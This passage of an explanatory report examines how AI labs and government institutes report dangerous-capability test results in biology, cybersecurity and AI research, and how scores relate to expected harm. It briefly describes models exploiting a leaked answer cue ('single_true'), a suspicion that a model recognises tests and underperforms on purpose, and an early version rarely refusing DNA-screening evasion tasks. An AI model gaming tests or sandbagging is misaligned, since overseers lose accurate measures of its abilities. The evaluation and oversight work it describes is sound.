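|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single mutations change the function of a human protein, SHP2 | R², the share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronavirus proteins let a virus into which mammals' cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
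| Which mutations will appear next in viruses that infect bacteria | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

"None of four" doesn't show how far each result fell short of its mark, and the distances vary a great deal. On the gene-therapy task, Astra reached 88% of the mark. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on that task, so it may be more useful to say that Astra covered 77% of the distance from that score to the mark. Astra fell much further short on the bacterial virus task. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the gap of 3.18 means that Astra assigned the mutations that actually appeared about 1/24 of the probability the mark requires, on a geometric average.

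Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both have a count of zero, but their distances from the marks also show how much changed between them. Sol scored 0.30 on the SHP2 task, and Astra closed a third of the gap to the mark. On the gene-therapy task, their scores were almost identical, at 0.528 and 0.529.

These scores cannot go into the formula for expected harm, because none of them is a success rate. A better rank correlation would help an expert choose which variants to make and test, but the number of failed experiments this avoids depends on how many variants the expert can test and how rare the useful ones are. A reader can't calculate that number from the thresholds either. OpenAI set them using expert guidance and surveys and, for the bacterial virus task, a baseline built from mutations that had recurred in other samples. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change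 them.

OpenAI had replaced two older tests, and its reasons show how a low score can mislead. One test asked the model to pick out which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0% against a mark of 30%, worse than Sol's 7.6%. OpenAI had not told the model that exactly one protein in each set was a true binder, but some interim versions worked this out from a variable name that contained "single_true". A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing. In the other test, the model had to design DNA sequences that beat those of a standard design program at least 90% of the time. Astra's designs did so 11.27% of the time. But other computer models scored the designs, so a high score might have shown only that Astra had learned to copy those models' mistakes.

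OpenAI does weigh severity, but only roughly. It considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it concentrates on biological tests and uses them to set the level for chemical weapons too. It does not quantify the difference in severity.

### A cyber verdict that rests on demonstrations

For cybersecurity, OpenAI ran six automated benchmarks but describes no pass mark for any of them. It also had Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. Experts gave the model a goal, the source code and some common research tools. They were allowed to watch for safety problems and check the results, but not to contribute ideas or steer the research.

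In the browser exercise, Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. In a separate exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw in the kernel (the core) of a hardened operating system, which let an ordinary user gain higher privileges.

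A model can qualify as Critical by developing such exploits for "many" hardened systems. Astra succeeded twice, so it can develop them at least sometimes, but a reader can't calculate its success rate because OpenAI doesn't state how many targets Astra attempted. OpenAI says it ran "several" of these exercises and describes two. If Astra succeeded on two out of two targets, a reader could be 95% confident that its success rate on similar targets is above 22%. If it succeeded on two out of ten, that lower bound would be about 4%.

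In its outside tests, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, a less alarming result than OpenAI's. The two findings are compatible, since the targets differed and OpenAI's exercises gave the model many hours and dozens of copies of itself. Counting the results would have given one success and one failure. OpenAI in effect based its decision on the success. That is reasonable when the level describes what a model can do, because a model that fails against one target can still have a working exploit for another.

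On Sandbox Bench, an internal test made up of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses, Astra broke into ten (45.5%) and Sol into one. Astra would have failed under a 50% pass mark, but that result might have understated the risk. All but one of the vulnerabilities in the test were previously unknown, so at least nine of Astra's ten successes involved a new flaw.

OpenAI gives less detail on how it reached its verdict on AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra had to fix 41 real bugs from the company's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It fixed 32 of them (78.05%). OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High capability, but its written account of the test does not give the threshold. With 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 88%. A reader can't judge how close Astra came without knowing whether the threshold is, say, 80%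 or 95%.

### Anthropic's model passed several tests and stayed below the level

Anthropic tests for two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A model at CB-2 can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

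On the CB-1 tests, the model passed the threshold on the virology questions and scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80. It missed the unusually strict DNA-screening threshold. The 0.01 margin on the first long task is too small to mean much on its own. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology questions, the scores of two older models moved by 0.03 and 0.04, enough to reverse their order. The CB-1 result had little practical effect because Anthropic was already applying CB-1 safeguards to earlier models.

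The tests for CB-2 matter more, and Mythos 5.1 did well on them. In one, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model received RNA sequences with measurements of an unknown property. It had to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the best person's score, and compared the model's average over eight runs with both.

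Mythos 5.1's average was above the 75th percentile for design and above the 90th for prediction. It did not reach the higher mark on average, but one of its eight runs predicted the measurements better than the best person did. If the rule had counted the best of the eight runs, the model would have passed the higher mark for prediction.

One success in eight runs suggests a rate of 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 47%. At that rate, a team that ran the model eight times would have a 66% chance of at least one success. That would help only if the team could tell which run was best, perhaps by checking the predictions against some of the known measurements that it had held back. Anthropic plots the individual runs, so a reader can see their spread as well as the average.

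The other CB-2 test resembles OpenAI's gene-therapy task and also comes from Dyno. Mythos 5.1 had to predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble, without labelled examples. The threshold was the score of a simple method using ESM-2, a protein model, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it. OpenAI's test also uses ESM-2 as a baseline but sets the threshold at more than twice the baseline's score. Astra would have passed under Anthropic's rule. The tests differ in data and scoring, so these results don't show which model is better at the task.

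Mythos 5.1 exceeded three of the five thresholds relevant to novel weapons: the lower thresholds for RNA prediction and design, and the one for virus shells. Anthropic calls these tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a low score would have been good evidence against CB-2, but a high score leaves the question open.

### The experts who settled it

The main evidence against CB-2 came from experts rather than automated tests. They tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a 3), another gave it a 0, and nobody gave it a 4.

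Anthropic identified four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It accepted the user's framing and gave overoptimistic plans until someone challenged it. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it had cited correctly. Its laboratory plans ignored the user's specified limits on space and staff. A success rate would not show these weaknesses, which bear directly on whether the model could replace a specialist.

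Three chemists are a small sample, though. Even if they were randomly chosen from qualified reviewers, the fact that none of them gave a 4 would be consistent with up to 63% of such reviewers giving one. Their ratings of 3, 3 and 0 also show how much the result depends on the reviewer and the scenario. None of the chemists found the model moderately useful, although their average rating of 2 would suggest that they did.

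The Frontier Design Group got a more worrying result when it paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and asked them to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

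CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, and Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely closed the gap in this scenario. However, there were only five teams, and if all five had been equally good, a generalist team would still have come first 60% of the time. The task was also defensive, and the teams did not have to make anything work in a laboratory. The exercise is a reason to doubt the CB-2 verdict, but it does not outweigh the weaknesses the experts found.

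The automated tests may also have understated the model's ability. The RNA task allowed the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), while people had up to three hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices the next version at $40 per million output tokens, much less than a specialist would charge for an afternoon. A well-funded team would spend more than that on the model. Mythos 5.1's results improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. Publishing the score at several budgets would show whether it was still rising as the budget grew.

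The weapons verdict also received less independent checking than other parts of the report. METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. For weapons, Anthropic drew on outside experts and had Dyno grade the RNA task, but it reports no assessment of the CB-2 verdict by an outside body. Because the verdict depends so much on judgement, an independent reader with access to the full expert reports could add more than another automated score would.

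On the published evidence, the verdict is still probably right, and Anthropic says it holds this view "with some uncertainty". Although its answer was no, Anthropic kept the restrictions on biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5, which are wider than those for its weaker models.

On a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people.

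### Overall risk in words

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it tries to state how much danger all its models at a given date pose together. The August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer than either system card to discussing expected harm. Its argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, consists of numbered claims. One is that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Others are that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" and that any catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

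This structure is useful because it separates the chance that a danger exists from the chance that safeguards stop it, and because it assesses each pathway to harm individually. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The words are harder to use because readers can assign them different numbers. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70% chance that safeguards would stop the harm. The chance that the misalignment exists and safeguards fail to stop the harm is then 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another reader who takes the same words to mean 10% and 50% would get 5%, about 17 times as much. Both readings are reasonable. Even a wide numerical range from Anthropic would show which was closer to its view.

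Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader can tell that the estimated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or increased tenfold.

Anthropic withheld figures relevant to the threshold for automated AI research. In September, it said that it did not see a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. That statement would be true whether the speed-up was 1.1 times or 1.9 times. The August report contained several relevant measurements, but Anthropic removed many of them from the public version because it considered them too sensitive. It had also stopped running its older automated tests in this area because recent models had exceeded the best human scores on many of them.

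METR later reviewed the August report and concluded in November 2026 that it understated the acceleration. The same month, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A reader with only the September verdict could not have seen how near the company was to the threshold. SecureBio has also reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report, and has described how an assessor with access to the unpublished evidence could state public conclusions about it. Readers would still be unable to do the calculation themselves, but they would know whether someone independent had done it.

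### Google's alert thresholds

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a verdict gives some indication of how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. A model that has reached an alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level above it is somewhere between the two, and Google has a reason to look more closely before the next release.

Suppose the alert threshold is a 50% success rate on some test and the Critical level corresponds to 80%. Models at 45% and 55% then get different findings, although both are below the Critical level. The Tracked levels add a rough scale of severity. Neither the alert threshold nor the Tracked levels include an estimate of how many people would attempt the harm or how much damage it would do.

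A reader can learn more from the number of challenges solved than from the finding alone. If a model solved eight of 12 hard hacking challenges, its success rate on similar ones would probably be between 39% and 86%. That range includes both the alert threshold and the Critical level in this example, so a reader could not determine from the count alone whether the model had reached the alert threshold, the Critical level or neither. The reader would also need to know how many times the model attempted each challenge.

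### What changed in the November reports

OpenAI changed its format with its next major release. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests OpenAI uses to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments". This makes it clearer which results a verdict depends on, but a worrying result in the informational group is not formally counted, so a reader should look at both groups.

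*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new exploratory biology tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A probability gives more information than a yes-or-no prediction, but 21 results are too few for a precise score. In another test, the model has to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without help. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for that test. If the company publishes the model's success rate, that rate can be more useful than a pass-fail verdict based on an arbitrary threshold.

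OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards would suggest new threats. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness" in this kind of open-ended work. OpenAI kept the details secret because they could be dangerous. That is a good reason, but readers have only the two experts' conclusion and can't judge how close the model came to suggesting a new threat.

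OpenAI's verdict changed only for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High capability in that area, less than 11 weeks after the company placed GPT-6 Astra below that level. In biology, the level stayed at High. Mowshowitz reads the results as showing that scores fell slightly on the tests for High capability and rose slightly overall on those for Critical. He doubts that the model is Critical but is not confident, partly because it may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

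SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, found mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability, which supports the view that little changed in biology. More importantly, it found that an early version rarely refused a task about evading DNA screening when the separate filters for biological content were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had always refused. A reader therefore needs to know which configuration a refusal rate describes, because rates varied this widely for the same underlying model.

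Anthropic's format seems to have changed less, since Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card covers topics in nearly the same order as the Mythos 5.1 card. The 5.2 card still covers misalignment risk as an update to the last full risk report, so a reader needs both documents to work out the current assessment.

### What each report supports

In the table, "expected successes" means successes on the test's own tasks, and a "tail estimate" is the probability of a stated level of severe harm.

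| Report or finding | Verdict | Distance from the mark | Expected successes | Tail estimate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, High biology | Yes | Yes | Yes, as correct answers | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, Critical biology | Yes | Yes, on four different scales | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Yes | No, because there are no numerical marks | On benchmarks, but not on the expert-led exercises | No | No |
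| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, novel weapons | Yes, with stated uncertainty | On the automated tests only | Roughly, from eight runs | No | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, AI research | Yes | No, because key measurements are secret | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, August 2026 risk report, misalignment | Yes, in words | No | No | In words, such as "very unlikely" | In words, such as "low" |
| Google, a finding based on an alert threshold | Yes, in more than two grades | Only as a range | Only with challenge counts and numbers of runs | No | No |

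## What do government evaluations and reporting rules provide?

Government institutes test many of the same models as the companies, but they don't have to decide whether to release them, so their reports contain fewer verdicts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) usually report how far a model got, how often it finished, and how it compared with other models. A reader can calculate more from these figures than from a count of passes. The rules on what companies must publish are less demanding.

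### Simulated networks at the UK institute

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, with a planted route through it. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* plots the average number of steps a model completes against the number of tokens it has used. Each line averages ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and a shaded band shows the range from the worst run to the best.

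The average number of steps doesn't show how likely a model is to complete the attack. A model that always stops at step 28 never completes it, but averages more steps than one that finishes half the time and otherwise stops at step 20. If the top edge of the band reaches step 32, at least one run finished, but the band doesn't show how many did. The band also tends to widen as evaluators add runs, so it isn't a confidence interval, which would narrow.

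AISI has published some full completions, which are more useful here. In one round of tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With a 50% pass mark, only Mythos Preview would pass. But the 95% intervals are 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5's results also imply that an attacker who could make five attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success.

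The result also depends on the token limit. On AISI's ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens has improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off in models released up to February 2026.

AISI also tests narrower skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. It gives each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks and reports the average success rate at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded novice to tasks for an expert. Readers can use those averages to calculate the expected number of successes at each level, but they would need to know how the successes were spread over the tasks to calculate the chance of solving a task at least once. The hardest level has only eight tasks.

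AISI reports that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones, and the extra runs won't help if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

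### Twelve successes out of twelve

AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security than its other ranges and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. With 95% confidence, the true success rate on this range is above 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and above 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the bound for GPT-6 Astra to 66%, so it matters that AISI disclosed it.

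GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, although the success rates alone suggest that the two models are equally capable. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. At those prices, $10,000 would buy about 60 successful attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra and 23 with GPT-6 Astra, though an exact calculation would use the mean cost. The headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

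These results also include the number of attempts, which OpenAI's expert-led hacking exercises lacked. In AISI's view, the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical in cybersecurity.

Multiplying the success rate by the number of companies an attacker might target would still be a mistake. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

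Because of the error, the test measured only the later part of an attack. If an attacker had a 20% chance of gaining a foothold, a perfect success rate from there would still give only a 20% chance overall. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which would let readers estimate the chance of success in each part.

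### A US evaluation with the numbers in it

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports both average progress and completions on The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best models in earlier tests finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

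Reports need both the number of completions and the average number of steps completed. On completions alone, the difference between 1 in 10 and 6 in 10 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057 on Fisher's exact test). The gap of more than 11 steps between the averages greatly strengthens the evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker. But the average alone would not show the most important finding for a defender, that a model due for public download had completed the whole attack at least once.

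The assessment also shows how easily a reader can mistake a partial score for a success rate. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. That score reflects credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 gained full code execution on none of the flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. But the chart's caption describes the scores as success rates, so a reader might conclude that Kimi K3 exploited about 13 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI also chart on how many flaws the models reached each milestone, which avoids the confusion.

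Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in 41 samples, so the 95% interval for its success rate runs from zero to about 9%. The assessment shows 95% intervals in its charts but not next to the figures in its text.

CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into a single capability score, using a method based on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different tests. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task 20% of the time, the stronger one would solve it 71% of the time. On a task that the weaker model solves 1% of the time, the stronger one would succeed only 9% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how hard the tasks are to convert a score into an expected success rate. Kimi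 K3's score is also less certain than the others because it comes from a single benchmark.

Some government findings compare one model with another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a capability becomes freely downloadable. The comparison is little help in estimating expected harm unless someone has already estimated the harm from Opus 4.6.

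### What the US government publishes about American models

Readers can learn more from the US government about Chinese models than about American ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, lists 2026 evaluations only of Chinese models among its announcements: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also lists an older pre-release test conducted jointly with the UK, but no results from 2026 tests of unreleased American models.

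The Kimi K3 assessment includes American models as a comparison group, which the institutes tested with safeguards disabled. The government therefore holds results that outsiders could use to check the companies' own reports, but the written findings give only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Companies may have given access on condition of confidentiality, and officials may not want to publicise the weaknesses of a model that is about to launch, though both reasons are weaker after the launch.

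Both governments are also working on uplift, which a cyber range can't measure because no people take part. AISI commissioned a randomised trial of AI's effect on less skilled attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. With one result per person, groups of that size give a 95% margin of about 16 percentage points on a difference between success rates near 50%, so the trial could miss a modest uplift, especially within a single skill level. Several challenges per person would narrow the margin somewhat. In the US, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

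### The same tasks, or tasks like them

A score can be precise for the tasks in a benchmark but much less precise for similar tasks, as with Irregular's ten attack scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse with it and which is the model's performance across the wider set of similar questions.

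Suppose a model attempts ten tasks 20 times each. It succeeds 90% of the time on five of them and 10% of the time on the other five, so its average is 50%. As a measure of performance on these ten tasks, that average is uncertain only because of chance variation in the 200 runs. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way.

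An estimate of how well the model would do on similar tasks also depends on which ten tasks the evaluator happened to choose. For this estimate, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, one success rate per task, with a standard deviation of 42 points. The standard error is 42/√10, or about 13 points. With so few observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 rather than 1.96, so the margin is 30 points and the interval widens from 46–54% to 20–80%.

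The table shows the effect of adding runs or tasks. The third design has the same number of runs as the first and a similar mix of easy and hard tasks.

| Design | Margin for these tasks | Margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 20 runs each | ±4 points | ±30 points |
| 10 tasks, 200 runs each | ±1 point | ±30 points |
| 40 tasks, 5 runs each | ±4 points | ±14 points |

Keller and colleagues demonstrate an approach that uses generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance pᵢ of success on task i follows

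log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

where μ describes the model's performance on a typical task and uᵢ measures how much easier or harder task i is. The method is "mixed" because it treats μ as a fixed number but the uᵢ as random draws from a bell curve. A computer finds the value of μ and the width of the curve that best fit the results. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator then averages the chance of success over the whole curve, including tasks that nobody has tested.

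A model's average chance of success can be quite different from its chance on a typical task. If a model has a 10% chance on the typical task and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 2, its average chance across all tasks is about 20%, because it does far better on the easier ones. A report that described only the typical task would understate the expected number of successes by half.

Keller and colleagues note that the approach also estimates how hard each item is and splits the variation in results into its sources. In the ten-task example, about 97% of the variation in measured success rates comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from chance variation between runs. An evaluator who knew this would spend the next month's budget on writing new tasks.

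The method assumes a bell curve, which fits the ten tasks in the example badly because they fall into two clusters. It also assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample of the population the reader cares about, but evaluators usually pick dangerous tasks because experts think they matter. With only one task, the method can't estimate how much tasks differ. AISI's 12 runs on Zero Energy give a fairly precise success rate for that network, but they provide no statistical basis for an interval across company networks.

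NIST's guidance is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a companion draft, AI 800-2, about how to run and report these evaluations, and noted that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping people make biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter agrees to estimate the "probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk.

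A count of passes contains neither of these, so it would not be enough by itself. But the chapter allows estimates in words. A company can describe a risk as "moderate", or place it in a risk matrix as unlikely but high-impact, though a matrix in words has the weaknesses that Cox identified. The company can also give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, and only this format would let a reader calculate expected harm.

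The chapter also requires companies to define risk tiers, which resemble the capability levels in their own frameworks. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. When a company decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for changes after release. This margin is a sensible response to the problem of the hard cutoff. A company with a result like the one on the mail server, just below the threshold after only 20 runs, would struggle to argue that its margin was adequate.

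Signatories describe their evaluations in a Model Report, which they send to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must explain how the company ran and scored each test and how it drew out the model's ability. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore have enough information to check a verdict when other readers do not.

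California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, puts more emphasis on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of those assessments". The law does not prescribe a format, a minimum number of runs or a confidence interval. A statement that a model passed three of four evaluations, with a short description of each, could plausibly satisfy this wording. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would take a legal risk by publishing a reassuring count that it knew concealed a serious result.

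SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would also be useful for estimating tail risk. The definition is based on a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could report the probability that its model contributes to an incident above either threshold, known as an exceedance probability, but the law does not require this.

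### A checklist for biological and chemical tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed more detailed reporting rules for chemical and biological evaluations. Their 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a threat, its design and scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, the model's performance, the performance of people or other baselines, and the interpretation of the results. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to judge a published report. The paper also includes examples of good reporting.

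*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. Each report included useful details that the others left out, but all three had gaps, particularly in their examples of test questions and their descriptions of the conditions under which the company tested the model. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows common practice in early 2025 but not whether companies follow the standard now.

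STREAM would fix several of the problems with a bare count. Readers could see how precise a score was and what it was compared with, and they could check the reasoning that led from the score to the verdict, but they still couldn't calculate expected harm.

### Reasons to keep results private

The best calculations need results for each task, but evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything about their tasks. If they publish a task and its solution, the next model may succeed from memory, as Astra may have done on ExploitBench. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how the institute builds its tests, explains that solutions to public hacking challenges leak online because competitors like to write them up. To keep models from relying on memory, NIST tests them on data that developers cannot see, in a programme it announced in July 2026 and that PYMNTS describes in *NIST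 Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Detailed results could also help attackers. If a report showed that a model reliably designs a pathogen but fails at growing it, someone planning an attack would know which kind of expert to recruit. Results from a test on real software may reveal flaws that the maker hasn't fixed yet. Companies may have commercial reasons for secrecy, and an evaluator who published against their wishes could lose access to the next model.

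These arguments support withholding a task's content much more strongly than they support withholding the numbers. An evaluator could report that, of eight expert-level tasks with five attempts each, the model never solved four, solved one once, solved one twice and solved two every time. A reader could then calculate that the average success rate was 32.5% and that the model solved half the tasks at least once, without learning what any of the tasks were.

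Even anonymous numbers can reveal too much if there are only a few tasks and outsiders can guess them, as they might with a biology test that follows the stages of making a weapon. In that case, an evaluator could publish results for groups of tasks and let a trusted outsider check the rest. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing data without handing it over. Such tools might eventually let outsiders verify a calculation without seeing the tasks.

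### A specimen results table

The Kimi K3 assessment has enough information to fill most of a better results table. The intervals below use the Wilson method, and the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| Field | The Last Ones | ExploitBench, full code execution |
|---|---|---|
| What the test stands for | Attacking a small, weakly defended company network after gaining initial access | Turning a known browser flaw into a working exploit |
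| Number of tasks | 1, with 32 steps | 41 |
| Runs | 10 | 41 samples |
| Full successes | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate, with 95% interval | 10% (2% to 40%) | 0% (0% to 9%) |
| Partial progress | Step 17 on average | Score of 32% |
| Results of individual runs | Not given | Number of flaws taken to each milestone |
| Limit per run | 100 million tokens | Not given |
| Cost per run | Not given | Not given |
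| Safeguards | On, but did not prevent the attempts | On, but did not prevent the attempts |
| Active defenders | None | Does not apply |
| Expected successes in 100 attempts | 10 (2 to 40) | 0 (0 to 9), on similar flaws |
| Chance of at least one success in 5 attempts | 50% (9% to 92%) | Needs repeated runs on each flaw |

The 50% is the chance that five of the ten runs, picked at random, include the one successful run. The interval around it is so wide that an attacker's chance of succeeding within five attempts could be very low or very high. A pass-fail test with a 50% threshold would give a clear fail, because the whole interval for a single run is below 50%.

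More runs would narrow the range. If Kimi K3 had succeeded in 10 of 100 runs, the interval for its chance of success in a single run would be 6% to 17%, and its chance of at least one success in five attempts would be between 25% and 62%. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 100 runs at that price would cost about $8,500.

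## Can test scores be turned into estimates of harm?

Even a full table of results gives only the number of successes to expect on a test. Estimating harm also requires estimates of how many people would attempt the task in the real world, how their chances of success compare with the model's test score, and how much damage a success would do. In quantitative risk modeling, analysts make these estimates one at a time and then combine them. The nuclear power industry has long worked this way, asking experts for numbers where data are lacking. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this practice to AI.

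### One scenario, step by step

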